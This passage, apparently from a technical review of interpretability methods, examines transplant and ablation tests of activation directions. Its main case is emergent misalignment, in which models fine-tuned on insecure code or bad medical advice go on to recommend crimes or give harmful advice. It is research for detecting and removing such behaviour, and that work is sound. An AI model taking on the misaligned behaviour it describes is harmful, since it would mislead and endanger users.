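With so many options, a researcher may be tempted to try several frames and report only the one with the best result. Suppose an ablation does nothing, and a researcher tests it on ten independent sets of prompts at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Even if the ablation has a real effect, the largest of the ten estimates will tend to exaggerate it.

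Selecting questions by their baseline rates alone is safer, but it can cause a subtler error. Suppose each of 100 questions gets a harmful answer 20% of the time. To give the ablation more room to lower the rate, a researcher samples five answers to each question and keeps the questions with at least three harmful ones. About six questions will qualify by chance, with an observed rate of about 62%. When the researcher samples new answers with the ablation on, the rate will return to about 20%, an apparent drop of 42 points, even if the ablation does nothing.

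To avoid this, the researcher can use the first set of answers to choose the questions and then sample a new baseline for the comparison. The new baseline would also be about 20%, and the apparent effect would disappear. The choice of questions should be final before anyone sees the ablation results.

Aamir and Bin Adil fixed the wording of their objections in advance, then found that some wordings provoked replies that dodged the question. A model told that its friends disagreed, for instance, might reply that it has no friends. Such a reply can't count as a flip, so these wordings left less room for the behaviour under study. The original wordings led to withdrawn answers in 0.9% of conversations, compared with 25% to 30% for three of the four alternatives. The researchers kept all the wordings anyway, because adjusting them to the models' observed behaviour would have defeated the purpose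 of fixing them. They graded the withdrawn answers a second time to separate real withdrawals from objections to the premise. Between 50% and 99% were objections to the premise, depending on the model, and the second grading didn't change the number of flips.

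## Emergent misalignment: both tests applied to one learned behaviour

Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may praise dictators or recommend crimes when a user asks about something unrelated to code. The behaviour suits transplant and ablation tests well because we can measure it with questions unrelated to the training. Drake and Eberstadt ran both tests on Qwen2.5-32B in July 2026, and we can compare their results with three other experiments on similar models.

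### The data and the direction

Drake and Eberstadt used two main harmful datasets. One contains 6,000 coding requests answered with code that has security holes and no comment admitting them. The other is the set of 7,049 harmful health answers. Each has a matched harmless set. The researchers fine-tuned both the base model, which has had only pretraining, and the instruct model, which has also had chat training.

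Misalignment was measured from each model's answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, each usually asked 100 times. A language model graded the answers using the same alignment and coherence thresholds that Nadaf used. Its misalignment labels matched GPT-4o's on 97.8% of 678 answers.

When trained on insecure code, the instruct model had a misalignment rate of 3.4% with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced a rate of about 22%.

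The candidate direction is the difference between the mean residual-stream activations for misaligned and aligned answers in the later layers. The code direction came from LoRA models and the medical direction from a fully fine-tuned model, because computing a direction requires a model that produces misaligned answers often enough.

Fine-tuning an instruct model can also undo some of its chat training, so the direction might only reflect a drift back towards the base model. To check this, Drake and Eberstadt computed a second direction from the difference between the instruct and base models. All four fine-tuned instruct models drifted back towards the base model by similar amounts (cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80), including those that hardly misbehaved. Only the insecure-code LoRA model moved towards misalignment along the candidate direction (cosine of 0.11, compared with 0.00 for its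 secure-code counterpart). This result is partly circular, because the direction came from insecure-code LoRA models, but the pattern held across five training runs with different random seeds.

### The transplant

Drake and Eberstadt transplanted a code direction by adding it at one late layer of a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model. They tested two pairs of models, with 2,000 answers per condition.

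| Recipient | Source of the direction | Misaligned with the direction | With a random direction | With nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Insecure-code instruct model | 71 (3.55%) | 18 (0.90%) | 11 (0.55%) |
| Secure-code model | Insecure-code base model | 67 (3.35%) | 1 (0.05%) | 3 (0.15%) |

In the first pair, a sentiment direction of equal length gave a rate of 0.38%. The misaligned answers covered all eight questions, and none were code. Counting only coherent answers raises the rates to 4.92% and 5.24%, so incoherence doesn't explain the result either.

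The result replicated when they repeated the transplant with directions from three other training seeds. Misaligned answers averaged 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, or roughly 23 against 9 with 800 answers per condition. They had to leave out a fourth seed because its model gave only one misaligned answer in 251 coherent prose responses, too few to compute a direction.

The 3.55% rate is close to that of models like the source, which give misaligned answers about 3.4% of the time. But the match is little evidence of how strongly the direction normally acts in the source, because the researchers tested a range of strengths and chose one. Misalignment rose with strength until the answers became incoherent.

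The source model couldn't serve as its own recipient because it had already learned the behaviour. More misbehaviour there wouldn't show that the direction can produce it in a model without that training. Drake and Eberstadt also report that steering the base model mostly makes it incoherent, so a direction found in a base model needs a different recipient, one that can express it.

That explanation fits the second pair in the table but not the first, where the recipient was the base model and produced fluent, misaligned text. It also conflicts with a later experiment. After the researchers adjusted the strength, adding the direction made the base model misaligned, while two instruction-tuned models resisted. Whether a model can express the direction may therefore depend on the strength used, and the evidence for a general difference between base and instruct models is unclear.

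### The ablation

For the ablation, Drake and Eberstadt needed a model that misbehaved often enough for a reduction to be visible. Full fine-tuning on insecure code had left the rate of misbehaviour near zero, so they used the instruct model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice and removed that model's own direction.

| Ablation in the medical model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
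| Medical direction, best band of layers | 9.8% |
| Medical direction, all layers | 3.1% |
| Random direction | about 22% |

With 800 answers per condition, ablation in the best band removed about 93 of 171 misaligned answers, and coherence stayed about the same. The all-layer result is harder to interpret because coherence fell. Nadaf describes a similar pattern in earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, where removing a misalignment direction at one layer cut the rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 4%, and removing it at every layer cut the rate to 0.25%.

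The code direction is a more useful control for the ablation than a random direction, because it also separates misaligned from aligned answers. Ablating it in the medical model didn't remove the misalignment, which makes it less likely that removing just any direction related to misbehaviour would have worked. Knowing how much of the activation lies along each direction would make this comparison easier to interpret.

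### What the two results show together

The transplant used a code direction from LoRA models, while the successful ablation used a medical direction from a fully fine-tuned model. The code direction can produce misalignment in other models, but the medical model's misalignment didn't depend on it. These results therefore don't show that one direction is both sufficient and necessary for emergent misalignment.

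When Drake and Eberstadt added the medical direction to the base model, misalignment rose only modestly, and the rise was clearly larger than in the controls only at the highest strength. So there is good evidence that the medical model depends on this direction, but only weak evidence that the direction can produce misalignment by itself.

Together, the two tests show only that, in this model family, at least some directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers affect whether the model misbehaves. Adding one direction can produce a little misalignment in a model that had almost none, and removing another can eliminate about half of the misalignment in a model that had a lot. The results don't show that the same mechanism is responsible in both cases.

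Ablating the code direction in a rank-1 LoRA model already trained on insecure code would have made the two tests better matched. It would show whether the misbehaviour the model learned from code depends on that direction. This model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, so by the usual sample-size formula, about 410 answers per condition would be enough to detect an ablation that halved the rate.

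### How much the training sets share

The degree of similarity between the code and medical directions helps explain why the code direction failed in the medical model. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from four harmful datasets: the code and medical datasets, plus risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice. They used whitened cosines, which adjust for much greater variation along some directions than others.

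| Pair of training sets | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
| Code and medical | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial | 0.12 |
| Code and sports | 0.11 |
| Medical and sports | 0.10 |
| Financial and sports | 0.04 |
| Code and financial | 0.03 |

All six cosines were higher than those for an unrelated direction, but five were very small. For comparison, code directions from different training seeds had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. The cosine between the code and medical directions ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, depending on the code seed.

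Raw cosines can be much larger than whitened ones. Whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. It also reduced the cosine between the base and instruct models' code directions from about 0.80 to 0.31, although both models had trained on the same data. Most of the apparent similarity therefore comes from the parts of the activation that vary a lot in general.

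The effect of an ablation, though, depends on the raw cosine, so even two fairly similar directions can be poor substitutes for each other. If the code and medical directions had a raw cosine of 0.57, like the financial and sports ones, ablating the code direction would leave 1 − 0.57², or about 68%, of a signal along the medical direction.

Other results suggest more sharing between models. Nadaf reports that Soligo and colleagues reduced misalignment by 78% and 90% when they removed one model's direction from models trained on other data. He also compared the activation shifts in three published 14-billion-parameter models, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. The shifts scored 0.90 on a similarity index where 1 means a common direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

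The disagreement may come partly from differences in the coordinates and the kind of direction used. Whitening shrinks any similarity along high-variance directions, and an activation shift includes everything that training changed, such as the tone in which the model gives advice. The training data could matter too, since bad medical, financial and sports advice are all prose, while insecure code isn't.

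Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components in three LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the same three kinds of advice. For each model, they computed a misalignment direction at layer 23. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the parent, and ranked 368 heads by how far this turned the parent's activation towards that direction.

Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were random and independent, the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001. The training may not have changed those three heads in particular, since a head can pass on changes from earlier layers. Some heads may also have a large effect on layer 23 after almost any fine-tuning.

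To test whether the shared heads have the same function in different fine-tuned models, Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one model into another. They first replaced the three heads' outputs in the target model with the parent's and measured how much its preference for a misaligned reply over an aligned one fell. Then they measured how much of that loss another fine-tuned model's outputs restored. The average recovery was between 59% and 119%, so the heads are at least partly interchangeable.

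This was a whole-output transplant between models that already misbehaved, scored on fixed replies the medical model had written. It shows that the three models use the heads in similar ways, but not that the heads can make a well-behaved model misbehave.

### A direction that exists before the harmful training

The directions so far came from models that had already learned to misbehave. Nadaf instead looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model write an answer under a neutral prompt, then ran that answer through the model twice, once with a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the writer.

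Repeating this for medicine, finance, sports and code gave a four-dimensional subspace for each subject. The subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical and random subspaces score 0.00078. Some of this overlap may come from the prompts, which shared a sentence template. But about 82% of the shared part lay outside a similar subspace for writing style, so a difference in tone doesn't fully explain the result.

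For the causal tests, Nadaf used a version of this subspace at layers 18, 24 and 30. He saved it before training any of the models he would test, so he couldn't have fitted it to their misbehaviour. His two tests are also easier to compare with each other than the two on Qwen2.5-32B, because both use the same subspace and models with the same parent.

He added the subspace's leading direction to the untouched model at all three layers. At a strength of 0.10, the added vector is 10% as long as a typical activation.

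| Strength | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% |

A random direction of the same length produced no misaligned answers at strengths up to 0.30. The drop at 0.50 isn't a recovery, because almost all the answers had become incoherent. (The misaligned rates average over groups of related questions, so they can slightly exceed the share of coherent answers.)

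This is much stronger evidence of sufficiency than a rate of 3.55%. But at the highest useful strength, the model without fine-tuning misbehaved more than the fine-tuned model, whose rate was 27.7%, so the push may have been larger than any that fine-tuning normally causes. The direction also came from prompts about a reckless and harmful writer, so adding it may work much like instructing the model to be one. The result shows that adding this direction can cause broad misbehaviour, but we need a removal test to learn whether fine-tuned models use it.

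When Nadaf removed the whole subspace from a fine-tuned model as it wrote its answers, misalignment fell by 36%, with an interval of 17% to 52%. Removing a random subspace had almost no effect. So the fine-tuned model depends on the subspace, but most of its misalignment remained.

### Interventions during training

Neither test measures the effect of intervening on a direction during training. Drake and Eberstadt did this by subtracting the misalignment direction throughout full fine-tuning of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice. The misalignment rate rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds. When they subtracted random directions of the same length instead, the rate was between 15.5% and 19.4%.

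Their explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose the model fits the medical data best when its coordinate along the direction is 3, so ordinary training would bring it there. If the researchers subtract 4 at every step, the weights have to produce 7 to leave 3 for the later layers. When the subtraction stops after training, the coordinate is 7 and the model misbehaves more than it would have without the intervention.

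They also steered the 7B model towards the direction while training it on insecure code, which produced no more misalignment than steering towards a random direction. They take this as evidence that steering towards the direction during training can't install the behaviour.

But compensation would produce the same outcome. If steering supplies some of the coordinate during training, the weights need to produce less of it, and that contribution disappears when the steering stops. Other researchers have added a trait's vector during training to keep the model from learning the trait. So the failure to install misalignment isn't evidence against the direction's role in a finished model. The result is also weakly supported, because it comes from one seed and a model size at which insecure code caused little misalignment even with LoRA.

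Unlike subtracting a fixed amount, projecting a direction out during training sets its coordinate to zero every time, so the model can't compensate by writing more along that direction. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA while projecting out the misalignment direction in the later layers, then tested the model without the intervention. The misalignment rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% after ordinary training and 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. The model still learned to write insecure code, at a rate of 8.0%, compared with 10.4% with the random direction.

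Nadaf obtained a larger effect by projecting out his subspace during LoRA training on risky financial advice. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size, again a weak control, left it at 27.5%. The share of answers giving the bad financial advice the model was trained on also fell, from 90% to zero.

That loss makes the result ambiguous. The projection may have blocked misalignment specifically, or it may have stopped the model from learning to play any bad character. A benign fine-tune kept its skill under the same projection, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the study used the same alignment rating to score the misbehaviour and both narrow skills. Anything that makes all answers look aligned will lower the skill score for bad advice and raise it for good advice.

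Drake and Eberstadt also disagree with Nadaf about why steering away backfired. They attribute it to the data, suggesting that removing the direction helps when the harm is hidden, as in insecure code, and can backfire when the harm is obvious, as in bad medical advice. Nadaf attributes it to subtracting the direction instead of projecting it out. His result supports this explanation, since his financial data were obviously harmful and projection still worked.

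He cites the fall from 21.4% to 9.8% in the 32B medical model as further support, but that ablation took place after training, so it doesn't bear on the question. His experiment also used LoRA, while the steering experiment used full fine-tuning. The cleanest test would be to repeat the 7B medical experiment with projection instead of subtraction.

Nadaf then applied the projection to the weight updates instead of the activations. This stopped the trained matrices from changing in ways that wrote directly into the subspace. Misalignment was still 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in a run without the restriction. Training could presumably change the weights in other ways that still moved the activations into the subspace at later layers.

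Editing the subspace out of a finished model's weights failed as well. After the edit, adding the direction still began to raise the model's preference for misaligned replies at a strength of 0.15, the same as before the edit. These results apply only to the weight edits he tried, but they show that a direction can matter in the activations without being a useful target for weight edits.

### Repairing a model that already misbehaves

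After training, we can remove a direction or replace larger parts of the model's computation. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of five attention heads in each 3B model with those of the parent as the model wrote its answers. An informal experiment posted on a web forum used a similar method on a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give bad medical advice. The experimenter searched 1,008 components, chose 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19, and replaced their outputs with those the clean parent produced on the same text.

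| Intervention after training | Bad answers before | Bad answers after | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt, one direction | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |
| Nadaf, four-dimensional subspace | 27.7% | about 18% | about 28% |
| Haseeb and Tahir, five heads, medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir, five heads, finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Haseeb and Tahir, five heads, sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
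| Forum experiment, one direction | 29 of 36 | 18 of 36 | – |
| Forum experiment, 17 heads | 29 of 36 | 1 of 36 | – |

The rates aren't comparable between studies because the studies used different questions and graders. The forum experiment measured only whether the medical model still gave unsafe answers to medical questions, which is narrower than what the others measured.

Every intervention reduced the bad answers, so parts of the computation that researchers link to misalignment do help produce it. Only the 17-head replacement came close to a full repair. It raised safe answers from 3 to 27 of 36, and most of the rest were borderline. The clean parent gave 30 safe answers. Removing a direction instead of replacing the heads gave 10.

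The forum author concludes that removal works better when it is spread over many components. This may be true, but the head replacement also restored the clean model's values, while the direction ablation only deleted a coordinate. Setting that coordinate to the clean model's value would make the comparison fairer. The heads also had an advantage because a search had selected the components that most improved the model's choices on a set of multiple-choice medical questions.

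The head replacement may have done more than remove bad medical advice. It raised the model's preference for the right answer on unrelated science questions by 4.3 points in raw score, compared with 0.2 for 17 random components. Accuracy on those questions was already 100%. Prompting was also surprisingly effective. With three safe example answers in the prompt, the model gave 23 safe answers and 9 unsafe ones without any direct edits to its activations.

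The same approach worked in Llama-3.1-8B, but only after the author loosened a limit on side effects, because the setting tuned for Qwen had excluded nearly every component. Replacing 14 components then raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean Llama model.

Results from the three 3B models may explain why replacing a few heads helps some models more than others. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the five selected heads into the parent, its activation moved 22% of the way to the fine-tuned model's alignment with the misalignment direction in the medical case, 48% in finance and 52% in sports. Replacing the heads in the fine-tuned models also reduced misalignment least in the medical model, by 41%, compared with 75% in finance and 73% in sports. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, but the results are what we'd expect if the heads act through the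 direction and the medical model has more routes to it.

### Why adding the direction sometimes fails

The forum author also added the direction, scaled to half the length of the model's layer 15 activations, to the clean Qwen model and had another language model judge the resulting answers to 15 medical questions.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
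| Clean model, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Clean model, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Medical model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Medical model, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The tested direction produced one more unsafe answer than the random one. But on multiple-choice questions, it cut the clean model's preference for the safe option from 25.1 to −0.2, while the random direction lowered it only to 19.9. Judged by the multiple-choice score alone, the transplant would have looked successful.

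The author suspects that fine-tuning only rearranged signals the model already had, leaving nothing compact to transplant. Fifteen questions provide little evidence for this. Two unsafe answers out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%, so the experiment can't rule out an effect nearly as large as the one Nadaf found.

The tests also used different kinds of direction. The forum experiment used the average activation difference between the medical model and its parent on medical prompts. That difference includes everything the training changed in those contexts, so at a given strength, less of the push may be related to bad advice. Nadaf contrasted different descriptions of the writer while keeping the answer's text the same, and he pushed at three layers instead of one.

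The behaviours differ as well. A direction could make a model reckless on open-ended questions without giving it the specific false medical beliefs it would learn from training on thousands of bad answers. Adding the same direction to a clean model and testing it on both open-ended and medical questions would show whether the direction produces both behaviours.

### Small samples and related models

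Drake and Eberstadt collected hundreds or thousands of answers per condition from only eight questions. They treated the answers as independent when calculating intervals for the ablation, which probably made the intervals too narrow. The ablation also used a single training run. Haseeb and Tahir used nine questions and one run per dataset, but they accounted for the repeated questions when calculating their intervals. For the medical model, the selected heads beat the random ones by 10.6 percentage points, with an interval of 1.7 to 20.2. The finance and sports results are much clearer.

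Nadaf used 83 groups of questions and three training seeds for the projection experiment, so his samples are the strongest of the four. But he drew only one random subspace as a control. He also tested only one model size and one training method, so we can't tell from his results whether the subspace would matter as much after full fine-tuning.

The four experiments aren't independent confirmations, because all of them used Qwen2.5 models, along with data or models released by Turner and colleagues. Only the forum author tested an intervention in another model family, Llama, and that test covered the head replacement, not the direction. The behaviour also varies between models. Nadaf cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently across seeds. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Gemma-2-27B on insecure code, it wrote about twice as much insecure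 code as the model trained on secure code. But their misalignment rates were only 1.7% and 0.5% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

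## From a causal role to a location

Suppose a direction in the medical model passed both tests more cleanly than any in the emergent misalignment experiments. The argument that harmful advice lives in this direction would be:

1. Transplanting the direction into the parent produces harmful advice.
2. Ablating it in the medical model reduces harmful advice.
3. Matched controls do neither.
4. Both tests concern the same behaviour and the same mechanism.
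5. No other route does the same work.
6. Therefore, harmful advice lives in this direction.

Transplants, ablations and controls provide direct evidence about the first three premises. Researchers often leave the fourth and fifth unstated, and the conclusion can be misleading even if all five are true.

### The first four premises

The success of a transplant depends on the recipient as well as the direction. Nadaf's single direction made an untouched model misbehave in almost half of its answers. One vector can't contain everything needed to write fluent, reckless answers to many different questions, so the model's own weights must have supplied most of the ability. The direction seems to have selected something the model could already do. A very successful transplant is evidence that much of the behaviour was already in the recipient.

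Two true causal claims can also combine into a false one. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder didn't save his life. Now suppose fine-tuning raises the coordinate along d by 2, and harmful answers appear only when the coordinate rises by 10. Training moves the coordinate, and a large enough move changes the behaviour, but the move that training caused is too small to do so. Transplanting the natural dose, which is a shift of 2 in this example, avoids this mistake.

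Ablation rarely removes a behaviour completely. Drake and Eberstadt's most effective ablation that kept the model coherent still left almost half of the misaligned answers. Unless their estimate of the direction was slightly wrong, the remaining misbehaviour reached the output without using that direction. So the same result supports premise 2 and counts against premise 5.

Controls rule out only the alternatives that someone thought to test. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the edit in a coordinate transplant is never larger than the natural difference between donor and recipient, because the part of a difference along one direction can't be longer than the whole. Checking the edit's size against that difference is therefore no safeguard. In the two-number example of an inactive pathway, the donor and recipient were 2 apart and the edit had a length of only 1.41, yet it produced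 an output that the model never produced by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* suggests a more useful check, comparing how much ordinary activations vary along the part of the direction that affects the output and along the part that doesn't. If only the ineffective part varies, the transplant probably works through an inactive pathway.

Premise 4 can fail because the two tests change different things. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from an Italian version of the prompt would reveal where the model represents the language, while copying them from "The Louvre is in" would reveal where it represents the landmark. A transplant can detect only what differs between the donor and the recipient, whereas an ablation that sets a coordinate to zero also removes what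 they share.

The two tests match better if we swap the coordinate both ways between the parent and the medical model, on the same questions. Both tests then concern the difference that training made. Drake and Eberstadt's main tests, which used different directions, didn't match like this.

### When either route is enough, and when both are needed

Premise 5 is the hardest to test, because experiments on one direction at a time can miss other routes. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two toy circuits, which we can apply to the medical model. Suppose harmful advice can reach the output through routes A and B, each with the value 1 if it carries the signal and 0 if it doesn't. Both are 1 in the medical model and 0 in the parent.

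| Circuit | Parent after transplanting A (A = 1, B = 0) | Medical model after ablating A (A = 0, B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Either route is enough | Harmful | Harmful |
| Both routes are needed | Sound | Sound |

If either route is enough, A and B each pass the transplant test but fail the ablation test, because the other route still carries the signal. If both are needed, each passes the ablation test but fails the transplant test, because the parent still lacks the other route. Someone who ran only ablations on the first circuit, or only transplants on the second, would conclude that neither route matters.

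*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third circuit, in which the routes' contributions are summed. If each route adds 20 percentage points to the rate of harmful answers, transplanting A raises the parent's rate from 0% to 20%, and ablating A lowers the medical model's rate from 40% to 20%. A passes both tests, but so does B, and each is responsible for half of the behaviour. A direction can therefore pass both tests without being the only route.

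Chen and colleagues use both kinds of intervention to classify each connection. It belongs to an either-route circuit if only the transplant detects it, a both-needed circuit if only the ablation does, and an additive circuit if both do. This works only if the two tests are equally sensitive. Suppose A adds 5 percentage points. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 0% to 5% takes about 150 answers per condition, but detecting a fall from 40% to 35% takes about 1,470. With 300 answers per condition, the transplant would probably detect A and the ablation would probably miss it, so we could mistake an additive route for one with a backup.

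Ablating routes together is more reliable, but with twenty candidate directions there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets to try.

Mueller compares the either-route case to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one child changes nothing, but it would be odd to say that neither child broke the bottle. Mueller says that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated this exact kind of redundancy in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one still has some effect. The self-repair experiments show something more like a backup, where a second component compensates only when the first is removed.

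### What each pattern of results allows

| Transplant | Ablation | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the behaviour | Reduces it | The direction is the main route, one of several additive routes, or a relay for a signal computed elsewhere. The two tests may also have found different mechanisms. |
| Produces the behaviour | No effect | Another route is enough without it, or a backup takes over. The transplant may also have used an inactive pathway or an unnaturally large dose. |
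| No effect | Reduces the behaviour | The behaviour also needs something the recipient lacks. The ablation may also have removed something more general, such as the information that the question is about health. |
| No effect | No effect | The direction may only track the behaviour. One or both tests may also have lacked headroom or used the wrong layer, position or dose. |

Even with perfect experiments, a direction that fails both tests can still matter. Suppose harmful advice requires a third route, K, plus either A or B. All three are present in the medical model and absent from the parent. Transplanting A into the parent does nothing because K is missing, and ablating A in the medical model does nothing because B is still there. Yet harmful advice would depend on A in a model that had K but not B. This arrangement is plausible, since K could be the later layers that turn the signal into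 words.

In the top row, the possibility of a relay is a problem for the whole argument. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Copying the neuron's output into a run on random words produces "Prize", and disrupting it in the original run prevents "Prize". This circuit has no other route, so the neuron satisfies all five premises.

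But the neuron depends on the head to bring the two words together. If another neuron passed the signal on to the output, it would satisfy the premises too, and the argument would then show that the behaviour lives in each of the two neurons. A direction in the residual stream could also satisfy every premise at both layer 15 and layer 25. The tests can establish that a behaviour passes through a place, but it may pass through many others on the same route.

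### Copying activations and copying weights

The relay problem is worse if "lives in" also means that the direction stores what the model learned. Training changes weights, and a direction has none. Many weight matrices can write to it, and many others can read from it. Researchers have to move weights between models to find out which ones store the behaviour.

Copying weights between models can give different results from copying activations. For example, a component might multiply its input by a single weight. In the parent model, the weight is 3 and the input is 2, so the output is 6. Fine-tuning leaves this weight alone but changes an earlier layer, which raises the input to 4 and the output to 12. Copying the fine-tuned component's output into the parent raises the parent's output to 12, so the activation transplant succeeds. Copying the weight changes nothing, because it is the same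 in both models.

Now suppose that training raised the weight from 1 in the parent to 3, while the input still rose from 2 to 4. The parent's output is 2 and the fine-tuned model's is 12. Copying the weight into the parent raises its output to 6, because the component applies the new weight to the parent's input of 2. Copying the output raises it to 12. An activation transplant therefore includes the effects of changes in earlier layers, while a weight transplant tests what the component itself learned.

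### Two transplants between training checkpoints

*Copying Before Suppression*, from October 2026, reports both transplanting and ablating the same attention head. The head learns to suppress the repeated name in the Mary-and-John sentence, and its mature weights reversed the early models' preference for the wrong name. The early checkpoint is the one where the model did worst. The table shows the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one.

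| Model | Early lead | Lead with the mature head's weights | Lead at the end of training | Gap closed | Gap closed by eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 3.790 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 3.093 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 3.226 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

The control strengthens that result, because copying eight other heads transferred far more weights but closed much less of the gap. In the 410M model, also copying the weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share of the gap closed to 88.1%.

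The researchers also inserted the mature head's output, without its weights, into the early model. This raised the lead by 0.583 in the 160M model and 0.752 in the 410M model. A control head with an output of similar length changed it by 0.013 and −0.351. In both models, copying the weights had about three times the effect of copying the output. This is the reverse of the toy example, so one can't assume that the effect of transplanting activations is an upper limit on the effect of transplanting weights.

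Another experiment tested whether the early head was already doing the right thing, but too weakly. Multiplying its output by 16 moved the 160M model's lead only from −0.753 to −0.535. The early head directed less than 1% of its attention from the final token to the second mention of the repeated name, compared with 93% at the end of training. The head still had to learn where to attend, and scaling its output doesn't change that.

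The head isn't the skill's only location. Replacing its output with an average in the mature 160M model cut the correct name's lead from 3.790 to 1.131, but the model still ranked that name higher 78% of the time.

### Weight patching

In April 2026, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, used both kinds of transplant to compare base Llama models with their instruction-tuned versions. One task was to follow an instruction to answer in capital letters. The researchers first found a direction by averaging the difference between the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction. They then copied one component at a time into the base model and measured how far its activation turned towards that direction:

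effect = (similarity after copying − base similarity) / (tuned similarity − base similarity)

Copying activations mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights mostly picked out individual MLP neurons in the early layers. The two sets overlapped little. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are likely sources of the change, and that the heads gather and route what the neurons produce.

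Further tests support this division. Ablating a few of the selected heads badly damaged the tuned model's performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it, as we would expect if they relay a signal from elsewhere. Ablating the selected neurons also damaged performance, and restoring them alone recovered much of it. The researchers then traced which neurons supplied the top 20 heads. For the capital-letters task, an average of 51% of these neurons were also among those selected by copying weights. The average over six tasks was 35%.

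The comparison may understate the heads' role, though. The researchers copied only two of the four sets of weights that define a head, because in some models several heads share the other two. If training changed the shared weights, the comparison would not count that change toward any head. Most of the neuron rankings also came from an approximation, which agreed with the exact method on about 80% of the top neurons in the 3-billion-parameter model but only about half in the larger ones.

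Like activation transplants, weight transplants can miss changes that produce a behaviour only in combination. Sun and colleagues found that ablating a fairly small set of early neurons could make performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the collapse. In one test they restored 2,000 neurons together. They may have located much of the instruction-following change, but the location isn't compact. They also note that "source" here is relative to the pair of models and the size of the parts they exchanged.

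### Grafting weights during a run

Weight patching keeps the new weights in place for the whole text. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, switch between the parent's weights and the fine-tuned weights from one token to the next:

- If g(c, t) = 1, component c uses its fine-tuned weights at token t.
- If g(c, t) = 0, it uses the parent's weights there.

Grafting solves a problem with activation transplants. Replacing the residual stream at layer 17 replaces everything earlier layers wrote there, so we can't tell whether layer 17 looked up a fact or only passed it on. Grafting leaves the existing stream alone and changes the computation that acts on it.

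Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films, then asked them to complete sentences about an actor's co-star. They found that a model can add the new information to the residual stream while it reads the first actor's name, which they call enrichment. It can also look up the information at the last token before the answer, which they call recall.

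With fine-tuned weights at both places and the parent's weights everywhere else, the models performed almost as well as with fine-tuned weights throughout. With fine-tuned weights everywhere except these two places, accuracy was close to zero. An answer counted as correct if the right token was among the model's top five. The two places together are therefore nearly sufficient, and at least one of them is necessary. In some models and sentence types, a single route was enough for good performance, which is close to the either-route circuit.

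The routes also differed between models that had learned the same facts. When only the last token kept the parent's weights, accuracy was near zero in three models but much better in GPT-2 XL. Recall was therefore necessary in those three and partly replaceable in GPT-2 XL. We can't assume that a behaviour found at one location in one model has the same location in another.

To see what training had changed at the last token, Nief and colleagues trained a second model on sentences of the same form that left out the tested facts. This let them separate learning the task from learning the facts. Changes in attention mostly reflected the task, while MLPs in the final layers retrieved the facts.

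### Carriers in subliminal learning

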